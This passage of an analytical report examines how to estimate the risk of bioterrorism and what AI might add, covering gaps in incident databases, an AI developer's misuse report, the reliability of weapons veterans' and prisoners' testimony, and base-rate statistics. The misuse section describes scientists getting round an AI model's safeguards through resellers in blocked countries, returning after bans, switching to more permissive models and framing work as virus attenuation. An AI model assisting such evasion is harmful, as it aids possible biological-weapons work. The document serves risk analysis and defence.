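These omissions make the recorded number of attempts too low. They also make the success rate too high, because a successful attack is harder to overlook than a failure in someone's garage. Suppose another 130 biological attempts failed unnoticed. Righetti's count would then be 26 successes in 260 attempts instead of 130, and the success rate would be 10% instead of 20%.

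Leaving out failed attempts makes the number of attempts too low and the success rate too high. These errors cancel out when an analyst estimates how many attacks would succeed without AI, since 130 attempts at a 20% success rate and 260 at 10% both give 26 successes. But they don't cancel out when the analyst estimates what AI would add. If an AI system raised everyone's chance of success by ten percentage points, it would add 13 successes among 130 attempts and 26 among 260. The hidden failures matter because AI might help the people who failed. Some of them would have quit anyway or found a bomb easier, so the estimate of 26 added successes is probably too high.

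Biological attacks can also succeed without anyone recognizing them as attacks. Health officials at first blamed restaurant workers for the outbreak the Rajneeshees caused in 1984, and establishing that it was deliberate took about a year. If other small attacks have passed for natural outbreaks, the record is missing successes as well. An attack that caused a large epidemic would be harder to miss, although investigators might still disagree about its origin.

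Failed attacks are even easier to miss, since they leave no patients. Investigators learned about Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological attacks after the cult's use of nerve gas drew their attention. A similar group that stopped after its biological failures might not appear in any database.

### Threats, rumors and excluded motives

Other errors make the number of attempts too high. Someone who mails harmless powder with a note claiming it is anthrax may only want to frighten people. If a compiler records this as interest in biological weapons, the count rises and the apparent success rate falls. If 30 of the 130 biological attempts were empty threats, removing them would raise the success rate from 20% to 26%.

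A rumor of a failed plot has the same effect, while a rumor of a successful one adds to the record a success that never happened. *Toxic Terror* shows that a claim can survive for years because each author relies on the previous one, so ten books that repeat a judge's remark still count as only one source.

Strict rules reduce these errors but leave out real attacks. Of five toxin attacks aimed at US presidents since 2012, four had a criminal motive with no sign of ideology, and Binder's team excluded them from the terrorism database. That is reasonable for a historian of terrorism, but an estimate of AI's effect should include both kinds of attacker, because an AI system could help someone with a private grudge just as much as someone with a political cause.

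Criminal cases are also a reason not to assume that attackers need much skill. START keeps a separate database of individual attackers, both ideological and criminal. Twelve of them each killed at least five people with CBRN agents, for a total of 203 deaths. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. This is evidence that some mass killings with these agents need little training, though the figures don't separate biological agents from chemical ones.

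### Whose cases get studied

Researchers can reconstruct a case only if there are records of it or people willing to talk about it. Aum's leaders gave interviews in prison, and Soviet scientists talked after their program ended, but a careful attacker who was never caught leaves no trial transcript. Detailed studies may therefore overrepresent attackers who were careless or belonged to groups large enough to produce witnesses. This probably makes attackers look less competent than they are, although nobody knows how many competent ones there have been.

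The databases also cover countries unevenly. START's database of individuals covers 541 people who used or tried to use CBRN weapons, and 35% of them operated in the United States. Binder thinks the main reason is probably the openness of American courts. Elsewhere, officials may never publicly identify a suspect.

START doesn't know how much education 393 of the 541 people had, so an analyst who wants to know whether attackers lack expertise has to guess about nearly three-quarters of them. Of the other 148, 54 (36%) had some postgraduate education. If none of the 393 did, the share for the whole group would be only 10%. The true share could also be above 36%, but the people with known backgrounds are probably better educated than the rest, because journalists are more likely to mention a suspect's doctorate than the lack of one.

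### The gap in ricin cases

Ricin shows how large the undercount might be. Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, on a list in Wikipedia, which is roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists he spoke to felt strongly that the true "intention rate" was more than ten a year, over 30 times as high. If both numbers are right and count the same thing, only about 3% of cases become public:

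0.3 public incidents per year ÷ 10 people with intent per year = 0.03.

That low rate, which would make the public record almost useless for counting would-be ricin attackers, is based on an incomplete list of eight. In START's criminal database, about 20 of the 29 biological events (69%) involved ricin. Binder doesn't say how many of these took place in the United States. If the U.S. share was 62%, as it was for the whole database, there were about 12 in roughly ten years, or 1.2 a year. The detection rate needed to reach ten a year is then 12%, so a more complete list closes much of the gap without assuming any secret plots.

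The two numbers probably also count different things. In a public incident, someone has usually taken a step, such as mailing a letter, and the police or a journalist has disclosed it. A person with intent may only have looked for instructions or talked to an informant. If four in ten people with intent do something concrete, and three in ten of those cases become public, ten people with intent would produce 1.2 public cases a year (10 × 0.4 × 0.3). These fractions are invented, but they show that the specialists could be right even if the police hide few serious plots.

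The specialists could also be wrong. They may know of cases that never became public, but Righetti reports their opinion, not a list others could check. Even if they are right, that wouldn't justify multiplying the number of epidemic plots by 30 as well. Ricin has a reputation as a poison that amateurs can make, so it may attract many people who soon lose interest. Someone trying to start an epidemic would probably have to work longer and buy more equipment, which would give the police more chances to notice.

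### Misuse reports from AI developers

AI companies can see what people ask for before they act, which the databases nearly always miss. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons. The company believes no private company had published such evidence before.

In the first case, Anthropic's automatic filter blocked requests for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The project was described as civilian, but a military institute was to carry it out. The requests came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within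 days and later began sending biology questions to more permissive models.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined this work to its weakest ones, which the company judged had given limited, mostly clerical help. In the third, a customer of another reseller used a more capable model, Opus 5, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application concerned the virus family that includes smallpox, and the filter allowed the work because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and the filter let most of that work through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons.

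None of this shows that anyone intended an attack. Anthropic calls the people involved working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. Much of the research could help doctors treat disease or prepare for an outbreak. Hiding their location is weak evidence of a harmful purpose, because anyone in a blocked country has to do so to use Claude. One researcher's request that Claude keep the descriptions of a toxin and a viral protein vague in progress reports is more suspicious, but a scientist might do that to protect unpublished work.

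The cases also involve government-linked institutions, not terrorists, so START's compilers would have no grounds to enter any of them in the terrorism database. But the headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, goes well beyond the company's claims. A compiler who relied on headlines could easily add five attempts to the record. Some of the older catalogues came to include doubtful cases in this way.

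Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search gives a better picture of how such institutions use Claude, but it is unlikely to find a lone attacker in a country where Claude is available. The lack of terrorists among the five cases is therefore very weak evidence that none have tried.

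The cases Anthropic finds depend on how it looks for misuse. It banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its location rules, so someone who did the same work from a permitted country might have kept their account. The chikungunya platform used a service for which Anthropic didn't retain the content of conversations. Anthropic also can't see what users ask once they move to another company's model or run one on their own computer.

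Intent is also hard to infer from the logs. Leong reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says users rarely ask outright for help building a bioweapon. Anthropic regards an openly malicious request as a sign that the user isn't very sophisticated. If Anthropic is right, the clearest evidence of intent will come mostly from people with little ability, along with some who are joking or testing the filter. A capable attacker's requests may look like those of any other biologist.

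Anthropic also has its own interests. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn and published the report two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over the industry's conduct. Anthropic uses the cases to argue for giving its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has verified. Its account may still be true, but outside researchers can't check it because Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, saying that identification could expose people to harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* adds that the company was unsure of the scientists' aims.

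Company reports of misuse would be far more useful to forecasters if they gave the totals behind the cases they describe. Five cases could come from a thousand suspicious accounts or from ten. To estimate how many people seek help with bioterrorism, an analyst needs to know how many accounts the company examined, how many it flagged, and how many of those were harmless. The same figures from several companies would help even more, because someone refused by one company can try another and appear in both companies' logs as two people.

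## Testimony from former weapons scientists and imprisoned attackers

Databases and company logs record some of what people attempt, but they rarely show why an attempt fails. Analysts learn that mainly from people who did the work, few of whom have talked. The best-known accounts of the Soviet program come from four of its scientists: Vladimir Pasechnik, Ken Alibek, Sergei Popov and Igor Domaradskij. William Patrick is the best-known witness to the American program, and a few prisoners are the main witnesses to Aum Shinrikyo's program.

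Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel also interviewed less prominent veterans of the Soviet and American weapons programs. They worked on those interviews together, so their books are not fully independent evidence that tacit knowledge matters. If the scientists they met were wrong in the same way about what made the work hard, both books could contain that error.

### Soviet and American insiders

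| Witness | What he was placed to know | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Pasechnik | Directed a Leningrad institute of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organization behind much of the Soviet program; defected to Britain in 1989 | Knew his own institute best; needed a new country's protection |
| Ken Alibek | Deputy director of Biopreparat; left for the United States in 1992 | Learned much of what he reported from others; later earned a living in biodefense |
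| Sergei Popov | Worked at the bench in two Biopreparat institutes | Saw only parts of the program; later worked with Alibek in the United States |
| Igor Domaradskij | Helped plan the program's genetic research; stayed in Russia and wrote a memoir | Had fallen out with managers he described |
| William Patrick | Led product development at Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological weapons center | Took pride in his craft; advised the government on the threat; helped debrief Alibek |

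The secrecy that kept these scientists from learning what their colleagues knew also limits what they can tell an interviewer. Popov could describe how an experiment went, but not whether the Soviet army had any plan to use the result. Alibek, as a deputy director, knew about more of the program but relied on reports from his institutes. Some Soviet managers faked their results, so he could have passed on an inflated claim in good faith.

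Philip Russell, a retired US Army general and physician, made a similar distinction in the Los Angeles Times article *Selling the threat of bioterrorism*. He considered Alibek reliable on anthrax, which Alibek had worked on himself, but thought much of what he said on other subjects was hearsay. The distinction mattered because Alibek was influential. Kenneth Bernard, a biodefense adviser to President George W. Bush, told the newspaper that Alibek "had a substantial and profound effect."

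Alibek also had a financial interest in the threat. The Los Angeles Times put the grants and contracts connected with him at about $28 million. That doesn't make his account of the Soviet program false, and officials still valued it. But he also raised the prospect that Iraq had smallpox or anthrax weapons, and in early 2003 he said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Investigators found none. Alibek's Soviet career gave him no way to know what Iraq had, so his mistake is better evidence that he was willing to speculate than that he misremembered his own laboratories.

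Alibek's *Biological Weapons in the 21st Century* describes him as a former deputy director of Biopreparat, but the subtitle of his memoir, *Biohazard*, inflates his role by calling him "the man who ran it." Publishers often write subtitles, so this is only slight evidence against Alibek's own reliability.

Pride can distort testimony in the opposite direction. Someone who spent 20 years learning a craft may not want to believe that a beginner could learn it in two. The veterans of the American program who told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed 20 years may be right, but they were judging their own readiness long afterwards, and the program's repeated reorganizations had wasted some of that time. Veterans may also stress the difficulty to reassure the public or discourage imitators.

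She also told Hear This Idea about Vector, a Soviet virus laboratory founded in the 1970s. Its first staff were leading virologists, yet they spent about five years learning to do weapons work, even with teachers from an older facility. This is better evidence of difficulty than a veteran's general impression, because an interviewer can ask several people when the work started and when it first succeeded. Five years may not be the minimum, though, because Vector's scientists were building a permanent state program and a small group might try to do much less.

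### How an interviewer can change the answer

Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. At first he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work step by step, and at each stage he thought of something else they would have to know or obtain. He also decided they would need a team, because one person couldn't have all the skills. By the end he had concluded that it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way when she asked them to do this.

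Her explanation is that experts overlook skills that have become habits. If so, the second answer is better, and a veteran's quick remark that the work is easy deserves little weight. But her method may also have led the scientist to call the work difficult, because someone who has to describe every stage will naturally think of obstacles. If she had then asked how a determined person might get around each one, the scientist might have moved partway back towards the first answer. An interviewer could test this by asking half the veterans for obstacles first and the other half for ways around them first.

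The choice of interviewees also matters. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and her colleague spoke to technicians, managers and administrators as well as scientists, which gave them several views of the same organizations. But they could interview only people who were willing and free to talk, and Russia still keeps much of its program secret. Laboratory staff know most about laboratory problems, so a history based on their memories might well find that the main barrier was in the laboratory.

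### Aum's prisoners

Richard Danzig wanted to interview Aum's members because officials were debating hypothetical terrorists after the attacks of September 11, 2001, even though a real group had already tried bioterrorism. He told VICE that Japanese officials passed on his request and that some prisoners agreed. According to Fox News' *Study*, the interviews began in 2008, about 15 years after most of the events he asked about.

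Bleek reports that apparently no one had questioned these members in detail about the biological program before, so Danzig's team had no early interviews to compare with the later ones. Bleek worked on the first stages of the project, so his favorable opinion of it isn't independent.

Danzig and colleagues relied heavily on Tomomasa Nakagawa, to whom they acknowledge a "particular debt". Nakagawa, a former doctor, had taken part in the biological work but had not led it, and was on death row for his part in the sarin attack. In a 2016 magazine article, described in Japan Today's *Ex-Aum cult member on death row calls founder 'criminal' in memoir* (2016), he blamed the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, for turning a religious group into one that made weapons and committed murder. This may well be true, but it also shifts blame away from Asahara's followers.

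Accounts of Asahara's motives affect how an analyst explains Aum's failure. Yoshihiro Inoue, a member on trial, testified in 1997 that Asahara had meant to control the world. In The Japan Times' *Aum Shinrikyo plagued by guru's whims, journalist says* (2003), Shoko Egawa, a journalist who had covered the cult for years, instead attributed its crimes to his impulses. If Inoue was right, Aum pursued a serious plan and failed, which suggests that the work was hard. Egawa's account implies that Aum's scientists may never have had a steady goal, in which case a more patient group could do better.

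Aum's members admitted to a long series of failures. Embarrassing admissions are usually more believable than boasts, but a prisoner has a reason to say that what he released was harmless, since it makes him look less dangerous. Police had collected samples after neighbors complained of a smell, and laboratory analysis later matched them to a harmless vaccine strain, which supports the members' account of the failure. Two members said the group had known the strain was harmless and had planned to alter it. The samples can't confirm what the group knew, so the failure is much better supported than their explanation for it.

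Danzig treated at least one story with suitable caution. Police in Australia had found dead sheep on land that Aum owned, and he thought the cult might have tested sarin there. He couldn't get the police report, so he put the claim "in the unknown category," as he told VICE.

Researchers can no longer question the main witnesses, because Japan executed Nakagawa and the other condemned Aum Shinrikyō members in 2018. *The Aum Shinrikyō Executions and a Society in Denial*, an essay by a writer who had visited six of them in prison, calls the executions a lost chance to understand their motives.

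### Sverdlovsk and the missing missile warhead

When anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the authorities blamed contaminated meat, an explanation the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first found plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and his colleagues went to the city to reinvestigate and published their results in *Science* in 1994. They used interviews and records to map where each victim had been in the daytime, then compared the map with weather reports from the time. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military facility, and farm animals had died further along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat would not produce.

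Part of this evidence was also testimony, but the investigators asked relatives for small facts, such as where someone had worked. No family could have known that the answers, plotted on a map, would form a line. Many such statements from people who had no chance to coordinate can be stronger evidence than one long account from a senior official.

Alibek discussed the outbreak with Tucker (1999) in the interview *Biological weapons in the former Soviet Union*. By then the *Science* paper had been public for five years, so his agreement with its conclusion adds little evidence. The map also can't confirm anything he said about events inside the facility, a military site where he had not worked.

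Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas made the broadest attempt to check such accounts. Their 2012 history, written with Jens Kuhn, drew on more than a decade of interviews. According to CISSM, a security studies center at the University of Maryland, they also used papers from the Soviet Central Committee and declassified American and British documents. They concluded that the Soviet Union never put a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile into service. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, notes that this contradicts others' claims. He doesn't say whose, but Alibek had described plans for such missiles in his memoir.

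The correction isn't conclusive. Most of the people the authors interviewed were bench scientists and their managers, who may not have known what the missile forces had. The authors could describe only two Soviet biological weapons in any detail, and Carus finds it hard to believe that such a large program produced so little. They also found code names for projects they could learn nothing else about. Alibek may have exaggerated, or the records that would support him may still be secret. An analyst should give his missile claim less weight without treating it as disproved.

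### Curveball

Testimony about biological weapons also misled the US government before it invaded Iraq. An Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named "Curveball," said that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. The WMD Commission, which President Bush set up to investigate the intelligence failures, found that US officials had circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign intelligence service that controlled access to him would not let the Americans question him properly. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies nonetheless declared with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The false claim about mobile laboratories, which was central to that judgment, came almost entirely from Curveball.

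Analysts had checked that his story was detailed, technically sound and consistent with other intelligence. American contractors had reproduced the design he described and reported that it worked. According to FAS's *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*, however, Leitenberg has pointed out that nobody has explained what this test involved. All this work tested whether Iraq could have had such laboratories, without showing that it did.

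Three other informants each gave one report that seemed to support him. The Defense Department's intelligence service had warned in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but his report was back in use two months later. Another withdrew his story in 2003. The official estimate attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources," so its readers could not tell how much the claim depended on one man.

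Analysts also had evidence against him before the war. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile laboratories used, but analysts decided that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's program before 1991, partly because Iraq had hidden it well. Now they treated a lack of evidence as more proof that Iraq was good at hiding things, so a search that found nothing could not count against his testimony.

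Facts about his life contradicted his story. He had said that his office began the secret program in 1995, but his supervisors told investigators that he had lost his job there that year. He had described a fatal accident in 1998, but travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time. The people he had named as the program's designers had never heard of him. The CIA thought he had probably invented the story to get permanent asylum, and one of its officers had noticed that he became less helpful once he had the right to stay.

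The damage extended to assessments of Iraq's chemical weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that an analyst told the Commission that much of the confidence in those assessments rested on the biological claims.

### Rules for weighing testimony

The best way to assess testimony is to check whether anyone has independently confirmed the particular claim. A CIA officer who distrusted Curveball argued that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to the places he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. Analysts should also ask whether one witness could have learned the story from another. Patrick and Popov both knew Alibek, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks. Officials who repeat a claim add no evidence for it. *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006) describes how the idea that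 bioterrorists were a huge threat to the United States became widely accepted under President Clinton despite informed dissent.

A statement that harms the speaker deserves extra weight. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that the Russian president Boris Yeltsin confirmed the secret Soviet program to American officials in the early 1990s. He was admitting that his country had broken a treaty, a violation Russia officially denies. However, the admission damaged him less than it would have damaged a Soviet leader, because he could blame his predecessors. Among scientists, the most persuasive admissions of this kind would come from a biodefense consultant who said a weapon never worked, or a proud veteran who said a task turned out to be easy.

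An analyst has to assess each of a witness's claims separately, giving more weight to first-hand knowledge than to hearsay. Alibek, for example, can be a good source on his own anthrax work even if he is a poor one on Iraq.

An early account is usually better than a late one if the witness was free to speak and had nothing to gain, because memory fades and witnesses read one another's books. Those conditions matter because the first official account of Sverdlovsk was a lie, and Curveball seemed to remember more while he was seeking residency. Comparing versions also helps, since a story that becomes more dramatic with each telling needs more support.

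These rules can make an analyst too suspicious. In her interview with Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how Western scientists refused to believe Soviet measurements of the quality of sapphire, which is used in lasers, because their own results were much lower. After the Cold War, a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and obtained the high readings in front of his hosts, who needed about a year of practice to match him. The Soviets had been telling the truth, but Western scientists could not have discovered this by reasoning about Soviet motives.

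### What a veteran can say about a novice with AI

A Soviet scientist who remembers everything correctly and has no reason to mislead can describe where trained people got stuck in the 1970s, how they noticed that something was wrong, and whom they asked for help. But he can't say how untrained people would have done, because the program didn't hire any, or how much of the trouble came from equipment that nobody uses now.

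Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends judging people by what they already know. Someone with no biology training has the most to learn, a civilian biologist less, and a former weapons scientist less still. Vector's history is direct evidence about civilian biologists. It suggests that a novice would find the work even harder, but not how much harder. Vector's virologists also had no AI system to ask, and they had to discover things that scientists have since published.

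The veterans' testimony about the organisms themselves should stay relevant, because living things still vary and react to small differences in their surroundings, whatever tools a laboratory has. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that experience with one agent helps little with another, so a group that switches agents may have to start again.

A veteran who says what AI will do for terrorists is making a forecast rather than testifying, and his career gives him only part of the knowledge he needs. The same is true of scholars. When the interviewer at Hear This Idea asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about an AI assistant that could look at a dish of cells and tell whether they were healthy, Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a machine could hold that kind of tacit knowledge and thought a person would always have to be involved. Her interviews show that experienced scientists rely on such judgments, but the interviews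 can't establish that a machine will never make them.

She also points out that, because the United States, Britain and France closed their programs decades ago, no current expert can settle arguments about what is feasible, as experts can for nuclear weapons. Governments can't ethically start new programs to fill that gap, but they can use the veterans' memories to choose what to test. If several veterans independently say that trained colleagues often failed to notice when a culture had gone wrong, researchers can give novices a harmless organism and measure whether an AI assistant helps them notice such problems sooner.

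## Base rates and the choice of reference class

Veterans can explain why an attempt failed, but a forecaster also has to estimate how often people try to cause an epidemic and how often they succeed. Forecasters usually start with a base rate, but this method is awkward to apply to deliberate epidemics because there is no established case since the Second World War. Zero events in 80 years gives a rate of zero, which would mean that such an attack can't happen.

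### Estimating a rate from no events

Statisticians get round this by asking which rates would make 80 uneventful years surprising. If the chance of a deliberate epidemic is p every year, and the years are independent, the chance of seeing none in 80 years is (1 − p)^80. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) = 0.037, or 3.7% a year.

If the rate were above 3.7%, a record with no events would occur less than one time in 20. But this is evidence only against high rates, because an empty record is more likely at a rate of one in a million than at 3.7%.

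To get a single estimate, an analyst has to assume how likely each possible rate was before looking at the record. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Under that assumption, the estimate after k events in n years is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With no events in 80 years, that is 1/82, or 1.2% a year. The statistician Harold Jeffreys gave more initial weight to rates near 0% and 100%. His estimate is (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), which for the same record is 0.5/81, or 0.6% a year.

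Both calculations use the same history, so the factor of two between them comes from the starting assumption. Laplace's assumption is hard to defend here because it implies that, before seeing any evidence, we should expect a deliberate epidemic every other year. Jeffreys's assumption has the same average, but the evidence shifts it faster. Someone with good independent reasons to expect a very low rate could justify an estimate below both.

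The record also does little to settle disagreements between forecasters. Suppose one puts the yearly chance at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. The probability of 80 quiet years is 0.997^80, or 0.79, under the first estimate and 0.985^80, or 0.30, under the second. The record is therefore about 2.6 times as probable under the lower estimate, a figure called the likelihood ratio. A reader who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 72%. A likelihood ratio of 20 would require roughly 250 quiet years.

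These base rates depend on when the record starts. Transformer recounts that in 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst plotted to use blankets to infect Native Americans with smallpox. About a hundred died in Ohio Country that year, though it is unclear how many of them his plan killed. A record that started earlier would have to include attempts like his, even if it excluded this one as too small or as the act of a state.

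There is also a case for using a shorter record, because nobody in 1950 could build a virus from its genetic sequence. Scientists did so with poliovirus only in the early 2000s. Using only the last 20 years raises the upper bound to 14% a year and the Jeffreys estimate to 2.4%, but only because there are fewer years of data. The earlier years are still somewhat informative, since attackers could have tried to spread a natural disease then too.

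### The 1977 influenza

The tally is zero only for deliberate epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of a "human-caused epidemic" includes accidents, and the 1977 influenza outbreak may qualify. That year an H1N1 virus spread around the world, 20 years after H1N1 had disappeared from humans. It was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses normally change as they circulate, so Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, concluded that the outbreak was probably not natural.

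Rozo and Gronvall considered three ways in which people could have caused the 1977 influenza epidemic, including deliberate release. The Soviet Union had a large biological weapons program, and the virus mostly affected people aged 26 or younger, the age group of most soldiers. At the US Air Force Academy, 76% of cadets fell ill within nine days. But experts don't believe that the Soviet program seriously pursued influenza as a weapon, and a simpler explanation for the age pattern is that older people had been exposed to the virus before. Rozo and Gronvall thought deliberate release was unlikely but didn't rule it out.

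A single laboratory accident fits some of the evidence, but researchers isolated the virus at almost the same time in three parts of northern China. The paper favors a different explanation, a vaccine trial that went wrong. Many samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait that scientists often produce when they weaken a virus for a vaccine. A leading Chinese virologist had also privately described trials that exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus.

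Others have reached different conclusions from much the same facts. Burke and Schleunes (2024), in *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic*, think that researchers thawed stored strains because a small outbreak at an American army base in 1976 had made them fear an epidemic, and that the virus then escaped by accident. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, state without qualification that the virus was accidentally released during laboratory work. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* treats the origin as unknown, partly because a laboratory that had released the virus would surely have admitted it in the decades since. That argument is weak, because Soviet and Russian leaders took 13 years to admit what had happened at Sverdlovsk.

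Whether the cause was a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident doesn't affect the tally, because people caused the epidemic in either case. The number of deaths matters more. Rozo and Gronvall give a death rate of about 5 per 100,000, slightly below that of ordinary seasonal influenza. At that rate, about 210,000 of the world's 4.2 billion people would have died, which is above the Institute's threshold of 100,000. But the rate comes from American records, and another influenza strain was circulating at the same time. Dhawan and colleagues note that estimates of the global toll vary widely.

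The origin of COVID-19 is also in dispute, so an analyst who counts accidents could defend a tally of zero, one or two:

| Human-caused epidemics counted in 80 years | 95% upper bound | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% a year | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 5.8% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 3.7% | 3.1% |

Counting 1977 triples the Jeffreys estimate. It also reverses the comparison between the two forecasters, since exactly one event in 80 years is about 1.9 times as probable at 1.5% a year as at 0.3%. An analyst who gives 1977 a 50% chance of qualifying can average the first two Jeffreys estimates and get 1.2%.

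A botched vaccine trial shows that a released virus can spread worldwide, but it is no evidence that anyone wants to release one. An estimate of the risk of bioterrorism should therefore exclude the 1977 flu pandemic.

### Choosing what to compare with

Righetti breaks the problem down and asks how often a person makes a serious attempt, which he defines as at least a month of sustained effort in a given year. He measures this rate in attempts per million person-years. A million person-years could be a million people observed for one year or 100,000 observed for ten.

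Attempts at AI-enabled bioterrorism are so few that an analyst has to estimate the probability of an attack from the rate of similar past cases. The reference-class problem is that a possible attack belongs to many sets of past cases with different rates, and there is no agreed rule for choosing among them. A narrow set resembles the attack more closely but contains too few cases to give a stable rate, while a broad set has plenty of cases but requires a guess about how much rarer the attack is than those cases.

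The third column below applies each rate to the roughly 20 million people worldwide who, Righetti estimates, have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and enough money to try.

| Comparison | Attempts per million person-years | Attempts a year among 20 million graduates | Righetti's view of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme beliefs that could justify an epidemic | 0.00002–0.01 | 0.0004–0.2 | Probably too low |
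| Past CBRN cases | About 0.01 | 0.2 | Reasonable |
| Plots to assassinate US presidents | About 0.1 (0.0025 in his appendix) | 2 (0.05) | Reasonable |
| Survey answers about these graduates | 0.01–100 | 0.2–2,000 | Probably too high |

The CBRN estimate starts from 13 recorded cases between 1993 and 2024 in which individuals pursued biological agents other than toxins. Righetti assumes that half of these people had a degree, because about half of those with a known education did. That leaves 6.5 cases among about 21 million graduates over 30 years, or one per 100 million person-years. Most of the 13 may never have wanted an epidemic, which would make the rate too high, while plots that stayed secret make it too low. He assumes that these errors roughly cancel, which is hard to check.

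Righetti also used case studies compiled by a colleague, Rose Hadshar, who asked whether each group would have pursued an epidemic weapon had the technology existed. She counted one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, and judged that together they were equivalent to about 2.5 cases since 1970. In his main text, Righetti settles on two attempts in 30 years and divides by 200 million person-years, which again gives 0.01 per million person-years. But 20 million people over 30 years make 600 million person-years, which would give 0.003.

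The assassination comparison has a bigger arithmetic problem. Righetti takes 32 post-war plots against American presidents from Wikipedia. In his main table, he gives a rate of 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. In his appendix, he divides the same 32 plots by an average of 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years and gets one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix is right, so the rate in the main table is more than 30 times too high. He seems to have divided the 32 plots by 400 million person-years, which was already the number of person-years per plot.

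He compares epidemic terrorism to assassination because both crimes are rare, take planning, and are often the work of one person. The slip doesn't affect this reasoning. He suspects that epidemic terrorism is rarer, but doubts it is ten times rarer, because killing a sitting president is such a specific aim. He also expects many plots of both kinds to be missing from the public record. One could object that assassins have a famous target and many predecessors to imitate, and that a gunman can believe in his cause without being willing to kill strangers all over the world. He uses more common forms of violence only as upper limits. For example, airline pilots deliberately crash their planes about once per three million pilot-years, and he thinks epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer.

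Righetti calculates the estimate from beliefs by multiplying a chain of fractions. He guesses from the relative sizes of online communities that between 0.05% and 0.5% of American adults hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmental views whose extreme form could justify an epidemic. He then estimates how many of them accept violence, how many of those act in a given year, and how many of those would choose a pandemic. The result is low partly because it leaves out people with no ideology, such as someone who wants to kill and finds a reason afterwards.

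The highest estimates come from a survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions). It asked what share of people at different levels of education would spend at least a month of 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon to kill more than 10,000 people. For people with doctorates in laboratory biology, the answers mostly implied between 1 and 100 attempts per million people. Two respondents gave one person in 1,000, which Righetti calls absurd, and he suspects that some people misread the question. For the wider group of graduates, the top of the range would mean 2,000 serious attempts a year, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of them would go unnoticed.

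Righetti's final rates are 0.3 per million for people with biology doctorates, 0.03 for other graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. He gives doctorate holders a higher rate because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed, and because the suspected anthrax mailer, Bruce Ivins, was one of them. In his appendix, however, he averages the comparisons with past incidents and the estimate from beliefs, and gets 0.001 per million (one in a billion) for the average person, with a 90% range extending to 0.02. His rate for other graduates is 30 times that average and above the top of the range. The error in the assassination figure may explain part of the gap. The attempt rate is best treated as uncertain by a factor of at least 100.

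### Two explanations for rarity

A low rate of attacks could mean that hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic, or that some people want to and can't. The historical record would look much the same in either case, but the effect of AI would be very different in each.

Suppose that in one world attackers make one serious attempt a century, and one attempt in five succeeds. In another, they make two attempts a year, but only one in 1,000 succeeds. Both worlds have a 0.2% yearly chance of a successful attack, so both would probably go 80 years without one. Now suppose AI adds ten percentage points to every attacker's chance of success. In the first world, the yearly chance of a successful attack rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. In the second, the expected number of successful attacks rises to about 0.2 a year, or one every five years.

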